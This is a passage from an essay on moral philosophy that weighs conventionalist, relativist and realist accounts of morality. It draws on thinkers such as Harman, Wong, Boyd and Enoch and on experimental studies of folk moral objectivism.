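Some theories connect morality with cooperation. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), argues that early humans had to forage together to survive, and so learned to hold their partners and themselves to common standards. As groups grew, he argues, people came to apply such standards to every member. Curry's theory, which he and his colleagues tested on sixty societies, also treats moral rules as solutions to problems of cooperation. The philosopher Philip Kitcher,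 in *The Ethical Project* (2011), puts more weight on failures of altruism. He argues that our ancestors were altruistic enough to live together, but not reliably so, and that they spent a great deal of time settling the resulting quarrels and invented ethical rules to remedy these failures.

In *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality* (2013), the psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban suggest that morality has a function less related to kindness, which is to help bystanders choose sides in a quarrel. If bystanders always support the stronger party, they create a tyrant. If they all support their own friends, the group may split into equal camps and have a longer and bloodier fight. They do better to choose the same side, which they can do by opposing whoever has broken a known rule. On this theory, condemning wrongdoers is much like driving on the left, because almost any rule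 will work if everyone knows it.

If morality solves problems of cooperation, its rules should mostly benefit the people who keep them. The widespread approval of cooperation that Curry and his colleagues found fits this idea. If morality instead coordinates bystanders, rules that benefit no one could survive as long as they are clear. The rule in Bhubaneswar against widows eating fish fits this second idea rather well. Morality may also do both.

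In *The Function of Morality* (2017), Nicholas Smyth doubts that theories of this kind can establish what morality is for today. Philosophers usually infer its function from its evolutionary origins, but Smyth objects that the societies in which it supposedly arose differ from ours in too many relevant ways. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm long before any animal used them to fly. Similarly, rules that once kept the peace among fifty people who knew each other might serve a different function among millions of strangers, or none in particular. The same caution applies to the claim that morality only marks acceptable choices, which is also a claim about its function.

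If morality did have a function, conventionalists could use it to criticize a whole code. A road rule that causes collisions is a bad one even if everybody obeys it. Kitcher holds that ethical codes make progress when they perform their function better, and relativists such as Wong and David Copp also rule out some codes by looking at the needs they serve. However, this kind of standard can approve of harm to outsiders. The Turkana's disapproval of cowardice helps men cooperate in taking other groups' cattle. If the purpose of morality is to hold a group together, this norm serves it well, and the victims do not count because they belong to another group. To object on their behalf, we would need a reason why cooperation should include them, and the fact that morality helps groups cooperate does not provide one. Anyone who judges codes by their function has also given up strict conventionalism,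 because whether a rule prevents quarrels does not depend on whether a society has adopted it.

### Could the rules have been different?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most conventionalist theories hold that conventions have alternatives that are in some sense equally good. Britain, for example, would do just as well if everyone drove on the right. But a society that allowed people to torture each other for fun would do worse than one that banned it, so the ban does not look like a convention.

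Conventionalists can reply that Lewis required only that people would also stick to the alternative if they expected it of each other, not that it be equally good. Some patterns that meet this condition are much worse than others. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that foot-binding in China was a convention of this kind. Families crippled their daughters because men would not marry women with natural feet, and a family that stopped on its own would have ruined its daughter's prospects. The custom lasted about a thousand years, until reformers ended it by persuading families to pledge together that they would not bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

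Foot-binding shows that a convention can be bad, which is a difficulty for the view that conventions are the source of all moral standards. A conventionalist could say that foot-binding was bad by the standards of the families who practised it, since many of them would have preferred a society without it. But this answer works only if the people who suffer under a rule have some influence on it. If a majority enjoyed torturing a minority and had nothing to fear in return, it might well prefer to keep the practice.

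Some conventionalists would accept that a society could have settled on a different rule about torture. Although he is a critic of relativism, Boghossian argues in *Establishing Moral Norms by Convention* that nothing in our moral concepts excludes this. He thinks the concept of wrongness consists only of its connection with criticism, blame and resentment. It does not specify which acts deserve them, so a person can deny that torture for amusement is wrong without misunderstanding the word. He remarks that the concept of football is more restrictive, since a game in which players mostly use their hands would not be football. Boghossian's argument seems to show that people could establish a norm that permits torture, but not that doing so would make torture permissible, which is the point in dispute.

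### Why keep the agreement?

If morality rests on an agreement, why does anyone have to keep it? The duty to keep agreements cannot come from the agreement itself, so it seems there must be at least one duty that nobody agreed to.

Hume avoided this problem by denying that the original convention was a promise, because he thought that promising was itself a convention and could not come first. According to Amadae (2011), Lewis's theory similarly implies that social contracts and other organized activities can arise and last without promises or even tacit consent. Harman's answer to the problem was that an agreement, in his sense, consists of intentions, and that people who intend to do something are already motivated to do it.

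These replies explain why people keep to the agreement, but not why it would be wrong to stop. Hume's knave does not intend to keep to it when nobody is watching. Harman accepted that someone who does not share the intentions may have no reason to adopt them. He regarded such people as outside the agreement, and in extreme cases as outlaws or enemies.

Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva object that people cannot negotiate moral rules unless they already know what "good" and "evil" mean and how to apply these words. Boghossian replies that people could establish a norm without words, by punishing those who do a certain thing, teaching children not to do it and resenting anyone who does. Language itself must have started without verbal agreements, since nobody had the words to make them.

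### Who gains from the bargain?

When unequal parties bargain, the stronger usually does better. Lomasky asked how we would react if we found out that this was why we think harming people is worse than failing to help them. We would learn that there is nothing especially bad about harming, and that the poor could not get the rich to concede more. Most of us would then become less confident in the distinction. Lomasky thought it would be odd if conventions were the foundation of morality and yet people trusted their morality less once they saw the conventions clearly. Harman objected that a relativist would not react this way, so Lomasky was assuming that relativism was false. Lomasky admitted this, but replied that Harman had defended relativism as the best explanation of our moral intuitions, and so could not set aside the intuitions that did not fit.

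Harman also argued that people can criticize a bargain from within. He imagined a society in which everyone, including the slaves, accepts slavery because they believe a myth that slaves are less than human. The society's other principles condemn slavery once people see through the myth, so he thought the masters ought to free their slaves even by the existing agreement. He then imagined a society whose agreement contains nothing that counts against slavery. He thought such a society was unlikely to exist, because people would find it arbitrary to treat someone differently for having been born a slave. If it did exist, we could still say that the society was unjust and its slavery a bad thing, but on his theory we could not properly say that it was wrong of the masters to own slaves, because they had never accepted any principle against it. Philosophers who find this conclusion unacceptable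 but still want to base morality on agreement usually ask what people *would* agree to under fair conditions, which is no longer a question about any society's conventions.

### Morality and etiquette

Philippa Foot argued in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) that the rules of etiquette, like moral rules, apply even to people who do not care about them. She concluded that this feature cannot distinguish morality from convention, although critics of conventionalism often say it does. One rule of etiquette was that people should answer an invitation written in the third person in the third person. Someone who considers this rule nonsense still breaks it if he ignores it. Likewise, a club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not take it back on learning that the member will resign tomorrow and does not care what the club thinks of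 him.

Yet hardly anyone believes that these rules automatically give a person a reason to act. Foot concluded that our continuing to say "you ought" to people who are indifferent to morality does not show that morality gives everyone a reason to act. She thought that people have reason to be moral if they care about things like justice and the relief of suffering, and she compared them to volunteers in an army.

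Foot compared the authority of morality and etiquette, not their subject matter. She did not think a society could make just any rule a moral one, as her argument about courage shows. In her later work, including *Natural Goodness* (2001), she abandoned the view that only people with certain desires have reason to be moral.

The philosopher Nicholas Southwood argues in *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2011) that moral and conventional judgments have different grounds. A guest who thinks it wrong to wear white to a funeral bases this partly on what people around her do and expect. If she learned that everyone there wears white, she would have no reason to think it wrong. But someone who thinks it wrong to torture prisoners does not base this on local practice, and would not change his mind if he learned that the local police do it regularly. Some philosophers, including Joseph Heath,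 doubt that we can separate morality from convention so neatly, but the two examples do seem different.

Southwood's account concerns the judgments people make and leaves open whether they are correct. Conventionalists could still say that people who condemn torture wherever it occurs are unknowingly relying on a convention. But they would then be correcting ordinary moral thought, so they could not cite it as evidence for their theory.

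### Duties that depend on conventions

A duty can also depend on a convention without being purely conventional. Harman (1978), in *What is Moral Relativism?*, gives the example of Jack, who ought to drive on the left in England, and Mary, who ought to drive on the right in France. Although Harman was a relativist, he did not count this as relativism, because Jack and Mary may both be subject to the principle that people should drive on whichever side law and custom designate. Nobody had a duty to keep left in England before the custom existed, but keeping right there now endangers other people, and endangering people was already wrong before the custom.

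Lewis thought there was a general presumption in favour of conforming to conventions, because a person who breaks one usually acts against other people's preferences and disappoints their reasonable expectations. Property may work in a similar way. A society's conventions may determine that a certain woman owns a house. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it would then be true without qualification that she owns it, not just true relative to her society.

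We could understand Herodotus's story in this way. Perhaps the Greeks and the Callatiae both had a duty to honour their dead fathers, and custom determined what counted as honouring them. A Greek who ate his father would then have wronged him, and so would a Callatian who burned his. But this would not work for every custom. A Chinese family that refused to bind its daughter's feet was breaking with convention, but if we should respect conventions to avoid harming people or letting them down, it is hard to see how the family could have had a duty to cripple her.

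This middle view does not settle where the underlying principles come from. Realists would say that endangering other drivers is wrong whatever anyone thinks. Harman believed that people may reasonably accept different moral demands "all the way down", and that a demand applies to someone only if he accepts it or would if he were rational and well informed. He thought that some professional criminals are rational and well informed and still have no qualms about killing, and that even the demand not to kill people therefore does not apply to them.

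## Is moral truth relative to a society?

Harman's relativism depends on his theory that morality comes from tacit agreements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most other relativists start from moral disagreement and argue that relative truth makes the best sense of it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Societies disagree deeply and widely about morality.
2. Many of these disagreements would remain even if everyone involved knew the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes.
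3. If a disagreement would remain under those conditions, neither side is mistaken.
4. If neither side is mistaken, each side's judgment is true relative to its own moral standards, and no judgment on the matter is true absolutely.
5. So on many moral questions, truth is relative to a society's standards.

Fieldwork only partly supports the first step, because societies also agree about a lot. But a few deep disagreements would be enough to make moral truth relative on a few questions.

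The second step is harder to assess, because nobody can observe what perfectly informed and careful people would think. Objectivists, who hold that moral judgments are true or false absolutely, believe that at least one side in a moral dispute has usually made a factual or logical mistake. A planter who lives off slaves, for example, has a motive to believe they are less than human. Relativists can accept this explanation for some disputes, especially between people who share a moral framework, but deny that it explains disputes between societies with different frameworks, such as one that puts family first and one that puts individual freedom first. Some objectivists have tried to prove that one framework is best, arguing like Kant from practical reason or like Aristotle from human nature. Relativists reply that philosophers disagree about these proofs as persistently as societies disagree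 about moral questions such as marriage.

One or both sides of a dispute can be mistaken even if reason cannot settle it. Nobody will ever know how many birds were flying over Athens when Socrates died, but two people who guess differently cannot both be right. A moral sceptic could say that moral questions also have answers that we cannot know. An error theorist could say that both sides are mistaken, like two villagers who argue about which of their neighbours is a witch when no one is. Expressivists could agree that neither side is mistaken and still reject relative truth, because they think moral judgments express attitudes and so are neither true nor false.

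Relativists therefore have to show that they explain the disagreement better than these alternatives. They often point out that, on their account, moral judgments can be true and people can be wrong about them. For example, if a widow in Bhubaneswar thought that the local rule covered meat but not fish, she would be mistaken, and her neighbours could correct her.

### One sentence, two codes

Suppose that Paul's society accepts a moral code, X, which permits suicide, and Ruth's society accepts a code, Y, which forbids it. Paul says "Suicide is permissible", and Ruth says "Suicide is not permissible". Relativists want to say that both are right, but a sentence cannot be both simply true and simply false. They can avoid the contradiction in two ways.

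| What depends on the code | What Paul asserts | What Ruth asserts | Do they contradict each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the sentence | Code X permits suicide | Code Y does not permit suicide | No |
| The truth value of what it means | Suicide is permissible, which is true relative to X and false relative to Y | Suicide is not permissible, which is false relative to X and true relative to Y | Yes |

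If the meaning of "permissible" depends on the code, the word works rather like "here". Philosophers of language often call this view contextualism and usually count Harman as a contextualist. On this view both speakers are right, but they no longer disagree. Ruth may know that code X permits suicide, so she can accept everything Paul has said. They are like two people in different towns, one saying that the sun is shining and the other saying that it is not.

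This is awkward for a theory meant to explain disagreement. A contextualist can say that people only seem to disagree because they wrongly assume that moral truth is absolute. But relativism would then be a proposal about how people should think, not an account of what they already mean. Alternatively, the conflict may lie in what Paul and Ruth want people to do. If they sat on a committee deciding whether doctors may help a dying patient end her life, they would vote against each other, even though what each said was true.

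Contextualism also seems to turn moral judgments into reports. An anthropologist who thinks suicide is terrible can still say that code X permits it. In *Morality Here and There*, an essay on LibreTexts, the philosopher J. David Velleman answers by comparing "permissible" to "to the north". A place can only be to the north of somewhere. A hiker who reads that a hut is north of a lake will not know which way to walk unless she knows she is at the lake. But if someone standing with her says "The hut is to the north", she does know. Likewise, when Paul tells members of his own society that suicide is permissible, he tells them what they may do. The comparison explains how a relative judgment can guide action, but not how people in different societies can disagree, since hikers on opposite sides of the hut do not disagree when one says it is to the north and the other says it is to the south.

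If only the truth value depends on the code, Ruth denies the same claim that Paul asserts. Defenders of this view, who include the philosopher John MacFarlane, have to explain what it means for a single claim to be true relative to one code and false relative to another. It cannot just mean that one code permits suicide and the other forbids it, since objectivists accept that too. They also have to explain why Ruth should object to a judgment that she admits is true relative to Paul's code. She can call it false by her own standards, but he can say the same about hers. Perhaps people argue because they need to live together and hope to bring one another's standards into line. That would give them a reason to argue, but it wouldn't show that one side has the better argument.

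### Where the standards come from

Relativists also disagree about what makes a set of moral standards apply to someone. Jesse Prinz thinks it is the person's emotions. He holds that an action is wrong if and only if some observer has a sentiment of disapproval towards it, and right if and only if some observer has a sentiment of approval. A sentiment is a lasting disposition to feel, so a passing bad mood is not enough to make an action wrong. Because people often have opposite sentiments about the same action, "polygamy is right" can be true when one person says it and "polygamy is wrong" true when another does. Society affects morality indirectly, because people who grow up together tend to learn to feel the same way.

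Prinz defends this theory with empirical studies that link moral judgments to emotions. But this link does not show that emotions make the judgments true. People who judge that a snake is dangerous usually fear it, but the snake is dangerous because of its venom.

Velleman puts more weight on how communities understand what people do. In the LibreTexts essay, he retells an account of a murder trial among the Sherpa of Nepal. The court flogged the accused man so badly that he was apparently crippled for life, but he still said he was innocent. It then flogged him together with his accuser, the alleged victim's younger brother, and neither changed his story. The prime minister recommended settling the case with dice. The accused man won two throws out of three, the court declared him innocent, and his accuser gave him a token gift. According to the ethnographers Velleman quotes, the Sherpa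 mainly wanted both men to accept some version of events so that they could go on living near each other, rather than to find out who had done it.

Velleman observes that we would certainly condemn such a trial in Europe but hesitate to condemn it among the Sherpa, and he thinks relativism grows out of this hesitation. An objectivist could reply that the same universal principle has different results among the Sherpa, perhaps because a community that cannot lock anyone away needs other ways to keep the peace. Velleman's relativist has to make the stronger claim that people with different perspectives can have reasons to act differently even in exactly the same circumstances.

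Velleman's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is that communities construct the kinds of action available to their members. People need to make sense to one another to live together, and their reasons for acting come from this need. On such a view, agreeing to a face-saving fiction might be a recognized way for a Sherpa to settle a quarrel, while an English witness who did the same would be committing perjury. Two communities with different kinds of action do not strictly disagree, because they are not judging the same thing. Velleman therefore does not have to show that neither side in a disagreement is mistaken. He claims instead that nobody can show one of these incompatible ways of life to be rationally superior to the others.

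But the kinds of action may not differ enough for this argument to work. The Sherpa and the English may have different ideas of a trial, but both know what it is to flog a man until he is crippled, and in either society the man has a reason to want it to stop.

David Wong and David Copp both think that human needs rule out some moral codes. In Wong's version, pluralistic relativism, morality has the function of promoting social cooperation and individual flourishing, and human nature limits how it can do this. Most people are somewhat self-interested, for example, so any adequate morality must include some norm of returning good for good. People also need families or similar relationships to develop into effective agents, so no adequate morality can demand complete impartiality. Several moralities meet these conditions, and Wong counts all of them as true. They typically share values such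 as individual rights and social utility, but rank them differently.

Wong argues that this theory best explains what he calls moral ambivalence, in which we see that someone we disagree with has a reasonable view, and so become less sure that ours is uniquely right. An objectivist can reply that a single true morality might permit several ways of life. For example, it might allow a society to put either family or individual freedom first, within limits. That would explain why both choices seem reasonable without making moral truth relative.

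According to Copp's society-centred theory, an action is wrong only if some society's justified moral code forbids it, and a code is justified only if rationality requires the society to choose it. The rational choice depends partly on the society's values, which vary, and partly on its basic needs, which Copp thinks are the same everywhere. Every society, for example, needs to maintain its population and its system of cooperation from one generation to the next. He thinks needs matter more than values in this choice, so justified codes will be rather similar, and all of them will promote people's survival, self-respect and friendships. If needs matter less than he thinks, his theory allows much more variation.

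Unlike strict conventionalists, Copp can say that a whole society is mistaken about right and wrong, because its code may not be the one it would rationally choose. But this also makes his theory more like constructivism, since it bases moral truth on a choice a society *would* make.

### Which society, and can it be wrong?

Most people belong to several groups. A woman's church may forbid abortion while most people in her country accept it. If moral truth is relative to a group, a relativist has to say which group determines whether abortion is wrong for her, or else accept that it is both right and wrong. A relativist could make moral truth relative to each individual. But then morality would no longer give people a shared standard, and many relativists consider having such a standard the main advantage of their view over scepticism.

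Relativists must also decide which society's code applies when people judge outsiders. If an English visitor says that the Sherpa court acted wrongly, we could assess the claim by English or Sherpa standards. Most relativists choose the standards of the person making the judgment. On that view, the visitor may well be right, and a Sherpa who approves of the court may be right too.

Dissidents pose a more serious problem for relativism. Benedict thought that "morality" was a term for socially approved habits. If so, anyone who condemns an approved habit is wrong by definition, however good her reasons. Relativists can reply, as Harman did about slavery, that a society's fundamental standards may condemn what its members accept. An American abolitionist in 1850 could argue that slavery was incompatible with the principle that all men are created equal, which most of his opponents claimed to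 accept. On this view, he could be right even if nearly everyone around him disagreed.

This reply does not help a dissident who rejects her society's fundamental standards. A relativist might say that the authoritative standards are those that reasonable and well-informed members of the society would accept, so the dissident could be right even if most of her society currently disagrees with her. But it is hard to see why only members should count. A slave-owning society's reasonable members might accept standards that its reasonable victims abroad would reject. If we count all reasonable people, the view is no longer relativism but something close to constructivism.

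Moral progress raises a similar difficulty. We usually think that abolishing slavery made the United States better, not just different. A relativist can again say that Americans came to accept the implications of values they already held. That seems to describe much of what happened, but it may not fit every case of progress, because people sometimes come to think that another society's values are better than their own. A simple relativist could call such a change an improvement by the new standards, but it would also be a decline by the old ones. Wong and Copp have a better answer, because they can count a change as progress if the new code meets human needs more fully than the old one.

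Some critics argue that relativism refutes itself, because if all truth is relative, so is the truth of relativism. Most moral relativists avoid this by claiming that only *moral* truth is relative, while claims in science and philosophy can be absolutely true. But a related objection is harder to avoid. Philosophers have argued about relativism since Protagoras and seem unlikely to settle the matter. If disagreement that reason cannot resolve shows that there is no absolute truth about suicide, it should also show that there is none about relativism.

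A relativist may accept that relativism itself is only relatively true, but then objectivists would have no reason to adopt it. Or the relativist may argue that reason can settle questions about the nature of morality but not moral questions. Neither reply seems very satisfying. If there can be a truth about relativism despite lasting disagreement over it, the same may hold for the morality of suicide.

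### Does relativism require tolerance?

People often value relativism because they think it supports tolerance, a policy of not interfering with people who act on moral judgments we reject. The American Anthropological Association's 1947 statement combined the claim that values are relative with a call to respect other cultures. But most philosophers think relativism does not imply tolerance. According to relativism, "people ought to be tolerant" is true only relative to some codes. The Turkana approve of raiding other groups for cattle. If their code permits this, the raiders do nothing wrong by Turkana standards, and a relativist cannot appeal to an absolute duty to leave others alone.

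Objectivists can be tolerant too. An objectivist may think that another society's marriage customs are wrong and that it would still be wrong to interfere with them, perhaps because interference usually does more harm than good.

Wong once proposed combining relativism with the moral principle that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. Suppose a society restricts its press for the good of the community. If a right to free speech is true only relative to our code, we may have no justification that its members would have reason to accept, so the principle tells us not to interfere. But the argument depends heavily on this principle, and a society that rejects it has no reason to accept the conclusion. Wong later argued that any adequate morality must value accommodation, which includes peaceful relations with people we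 disagree with and a willingness to learn from them. He bases this on the need for cooperation, the part of his theory that is not relative.

Relativists may nevertheless be more tolerant in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies that found some correlation between accepting relativism and being tolerant. Prinz regards this kind of effect as a point in relativism's favour, but the correlation may arise because tolerant people find relativism more attractive.

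### What do ordinary people believe?

Many philosophers assume that ordinary people are objectivists, and some argue that this gives us an initial reason to think objectivism is true. Ordinary usage matters to relativists too, because if "suicide is permissible" means that the speaker's code permits it, speakers should show some sign of using it that way.

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton students statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. One ethical statement was that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is bad. The students said how strongly they agreed with each statement and whether it was true, false or an opinion. Later they learned that someone else had disagreed with them, and said whether that person was surely mistaken or possibly neither of them was. A statement scored 3 for objectivity if a student called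 it true or false and the other person surely mistaken, 1 if the student called it an opinion and thought that possibly neither was mistaken, and 2 for one answer of each kind. A second experiment, with 76 students, asked whether each statement could have a correct answer instead of whether it was true.

| Kind of statement | Average score, first experiment | Average score, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
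| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

The students treated ethics almost like fact, but their answers depended heavily on the issue. In the first experiment, 61% called the statement about robbery true, but only 2% said this about the abortion statement and 8% about the assisted death statement. They tended to agree with all three, though less strongly with the last two. In later work, which Beebe summarizes, Goodwin and Darley found that people were more objectivist about an issue if they thought others agreed with them.

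Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, suspected that participants in such studies were thinking only of people like themselves. Most people know that January is a winter month in one hemisphere and a summer month in the other, but they may forget this when they talk to their neighbours. The researchers asked 223 students in New York about two acts: a man kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and another man tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In each case a classmate thought the act wrong and someone else thought it permissible. For some students, this second person was another American student, and for others he was a Mamilon, from an invented Amazonian tribe of warriors, or a Pentar, an alien that cares only about making pentagons. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that at least one of the two people must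 be wrong. Average agreement was 5.4 for the American, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar.

The same pattern appeared among 151 students in Singapore, and among 61 Americans who each judged all three cases. Another study varied where the killer and the stabber came from, which made no overall difference. The answers depended on who was judging them, as a relativist who assesses judgments by the judge's own standards would expect. The students were not relativists about everything, because when a Mamilon thought that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter, most said that somebody had to be wrong. Still, the average answer about the Mamilon's moral judgments was slightly above the middle of the scale, which suggests uncertainty more than relativism.

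Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, offered a different explanation. Participants may have assumed that the Mamilon took the stabbing for a ritual, or that the Pentar did not understand that stabbing hurts, in which case the two judges would have different acts in mind. In a replication with 615 Americans, the researchers found the same pattern, and participants credited the Mamilon and the Pentar with less understanding of the act. The researchers then rewrote the cases so that the child was healthy and the victim was innocent and unwilling, and asked 244 people whether only the judge who condemned the act was correct.

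| Who thought the act permissible | Sarkissian and colleagues: agreement that one must be wrong (1–7) | Sousa and colleagues: same question (1–7) | Sousa and colleagues: "only one is correct", rewritten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another American | 5.4 | 5.8 | 82% |
| A Mamilon | 4.4 | 4.9 | 74% |
| A Pentar | 3.2 | 4.3 | 53% |

In a further study, 70% of participants said that only the American was correct when the Pentar felt no pain but understood that human beings do not want to be stabbed, and 48% said so when the Pentar did not understand this. Finally, the researchers described a Mamilon who kills his healthy child for being unattractive, in a society that accepts the practice. Of those who read this case, 92% agreed with an outsider who called the act inherently wrong, whatever the cultural norms. Only 37% agreed when the child had a deadly and contagious disease, but some of the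 others may simply have thought that such a killing was not wrong.

These results suggest that most Americans are not relativists about acts they consider clearly unjust. But other methods produce very different results. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) criticized earlier studies for leaving out answers that some participants would have preferred, and gave their own participants a wider choice. After excluding 55 people, mostly for careless answers, they analysed the responses of 117. These participants chose anti-realist answers, which deny that moral truths are independent of what people think, 77% of the time on questions about morality in general and almost 90% of the time on questions about particular issues. The most popular answers were cultural relativism and the view that moral truth depends on the individual.

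However, most of their questions offered more anti-realist answers than realist ones. In one task, four of the six theories were anti-realist, and 68% of participants picked one of those four. Random choice would have produced about 67%. On some other tasks the anti-realist share was well above chance, so guessing cannot explain the whole result.

A deeper problem is that participants may misunderstand the questions. Bush and Moss argue in *Misunderstanding Metaethics* (2020) that most people do not interpret them as researchers intend. When someone says that a Mamilon's view is "correct", she may only mean that it makes sense given how he grew up, which an objectivist could accept. Belief in objective morality may not be a single attitude either. *Folk moral objectivism and its measurement* (2019) identifies three separate dimensions of it. People who thought that moral truth was universal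 had more punitive attitudes towards those who break norms, while people who thought that it was independent had less punitive ones.

Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, propose that people take positions on whether morality is relative partly to show how much disagreement they will tolerate. This could explain why people give relativist answers about some issues and objectivist answers about others. In one study, 210 Americans read a statement about moral disagreement attributed to a man called John. Some read that at most one side can be correct, and others that each side can be correct by its own standards. Participants rated the relativist John as more tolerant and empathic, and as a better friend or neighbour. In a second study, people also considered objectivists more serious about morality.

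People's answers changed depending on whether the researchers asked them to impress someone who agreed with them or someone who disagreed. But telling participants only that such a person would evaluate them had no effect. Either being told this did not make them worry about their reputation, or such worries influence what people say about morality less than the theory suggests.

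## What do realists say makes a moral claim true?

People who reject relativism still have to say what makes a random stabbing wrong, if not the code of some society. Moral realists agree that no one's attitudes make it wrong, but they divide into two families over what does. Naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, like those that psychologists and historians study, while non-naturalists hold that they are a distinct kind of fact. The two families also give different explanations of how people can learn moral truths from their society.

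### Goodness as a natural property

Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) starts from human needs. Some are medical, and others are probably social or psychological, such as friendship, cooperation, artistic expression and control over one's own life. Boyd argues that the things that satisfy these needs support one another when people enjoy them in moderation, and that arrangements such as mutual respect, democracy and access to education help hold them together. He calls this a homeostatic cluster, after the processes that keep a living body stable. In his view, moral goodness consists of the cluster and whatever sustains it, and an action or policy is good to the extent that it fosters these things.

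Realists can compare goodness to health. Strength, sound sleep and good digestion tend to go together because the body's organs support each other, and a person can lack one of them and still be fairly healthy. People talked about health long before they knew much about what it consists of, and they could be wrong about it. If goodness is like this, whether slavery is bad depends on what it does to people, and a society cannot change that by approving of slavery.

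Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, describes Boyd's essay as the classic manifesto of "Cornell realism", a school that also includes Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink. Cornell realists think moral facts are natural facts, but they do not think we could define "good" in scientific vocabulary. They see moral facts as natural much as biological facts are physical, even though nobody can translate biology into physics.

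Boyd argues that a social upbringing can lead to moral knowledge. A chemistry student gets most of her beliefs about chemistry from teachers and textbooks, and she uses those beliefs to interpret her experiments. This works because the tradition she joins is roughly true. Boyd thinks moral traditions can also be roughly true, because human beings could hardly fail to notice many of their own and each other's needs. They then learned more from what he calls naturally occurring social experiments. He argues, for example, that people could recognize how deeply wrong slavery was only after they had seen, in the first limited democracies, what self-government does for people.

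The tradition need not be right about everything. Boyd points out that nearly all biologists before Darwin believed that God had designed each species, but still gathered the knowledge of anatomy and behaviour that Darwin needed. He also doesn't deny that powerful people shape moral beliefs. The doctrine of the divine right of kings served kings and aristocrats, but Boyd argues that it could persuade other people only because talk of rights was often connected with their real needs.

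His account is most convincing for needs that people recognize in themselves and their neighbours. It does less to explain why a tradition should come to count the needs of outsiders. The groups Sumner described, which plundered outsiders, presumably knew that their victims also needed food and safety. They lacked concern for their victims more than information about human needs.

Critics have also objected to Boyd's view that the word "good" refers to the cluster of human goods because that cluster has largely guided how people use the word. Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, discusses a thought experiment by Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons that threatens this view. Suppose that people on a distant planet use "good" just as we do, to praise actions and decide what to do, but some other natural property guides their use of it, perhaps because their psychology differs from ours.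 On Boyd's account, their word would refer to that other property. If one of them called an act good and one of us called it bad, both could be right and they would not be disagreeing, although they seem to be. Contextualists have the same trouble with Paul and Ruth's argument about suicide. Boyd's account has less trouble than theirs if it covers only human beings, whose needs are much the same everywhere, but then how far his realism extends depends on how alike people are.

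### Facts of their own kind

Non-naturalists think that a full scientific description of an act would leave out whether it is right or wrong. If a man kicks a sleeping dog for fun, scientists can establish that the dog is in pain and the man is amused. Non-naturalists say that these facts make the kick wrong, but that its wrongness is not the same thing as the pain, the amusement or any other natural fact. G. E. Moore gave a famous argument for this view in 1903. Whatever natural property we choose, such as being pleasant, we can know that something has it and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Naturalists answer that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though water is H₂O.

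In *The moral fixed points*, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014) define a non-natural moral truth as one that is neither identical with a natural fact nor made true by natural facts alone. They admit that "natural" is hard to define exactly, and rely partly on lists of examples. Protons, light waves and being in pain count as natural because we can study them empirically or use them in scientific explanations, while God and moral wrongness are candidates for being non-natural.

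If moral facts are not natural, people cannot discover them by observation alone. Non-naturalists usually compare them to mathematical facts. Enoch, in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, notes that we seldom doubt mathematical knowledge exists, though nobody gets it by looking through a microscope. Like C. S. Lewis's multiplication table, the comparison also explains how people can learn moral truths from others without society having invented them. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau accept that people may need experience to acquire a concept, but hold that they can then know some truths just by understanding it. On this view, a child learns what "promise" and "wrong" mean from the people around her, and can then work out for herself that it is wrong to break a promise merely because keeping it is inconvenient.

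The weak point in the comparison with mathematics is that mathematicians have proofs. If a teacher gets a multiplication wrong, a pupil can show her the mistake, and she will normally accept it. Enoch concedes that ethics has no uncontroversial method, but denies that it has no method at all. He thinks we need a general theory of how people know things without observation, and hopes that any plausible theory would cover morality too.

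### If everyone approved

Realists' best-known argument against conventionalism is that something terrible would still be wrong if everybody approved of it. Enoch supports this by comparing three claims. Top hats are out of fashion, but they would not be if we all wore them and thought them smart. Smoking causes cancer, and it still would if we all thought it harmless. Discrimination against women is wrong, and most of us think it would still be wrong if everyone favoured it, so in this respect wrongness is like the danger of smoking rather than fashion.

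This is awkward for strict conventionalists such as Sumner, who have to say that discrimination would be right in the imagined society. A relativist who judges by the speaker's own standards does not have to say this. If people had always used the word "leg" for tails as well as legs, a horse would still have had four legs, because we describe the imagined case in our words, not theirs. Similarly, this relativist can say that we judge the imagined society by our own code, which condemns discrimination everywhere. The test therefore does not refute every form of relativism. But the relativist must still accept that members of that society would speak truly, by their own standards, when they called discrimination right, whereas Enoch would say that they had missed something important.

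Another of Enoch's tests is based on a joke he borrowed from Korsgaard. A child says he is glad that he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. This is funny because the only thing wrong with spinach, for him, is that he dislikes it. It isn't funny when a man says he is glad that he grew up in the United States in the late twentieth century, because in the eighteenth he would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong. The man knows that he owes his belief to his time and place, and he still thinks, without any obvious confusion, that it is true and that the belief he would otherwise have had is false.

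Enoch claims only that these tests show that moral claims *aspire* to objectivity, in his phrase, and so that anyone who believes that some things are wrong is already committed to objective moral truths. The tests do not show that such truths exist. Many religious people would say that the doctrines of their faith would still be true if everybody stopped believing them, and that they are lucky to have been brought up in it, but it does not follow that the doctrines are true. An error theorist could accept all of this and conclude that we should stop believing that anything is wrong.

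### Tastes and moral conflicts

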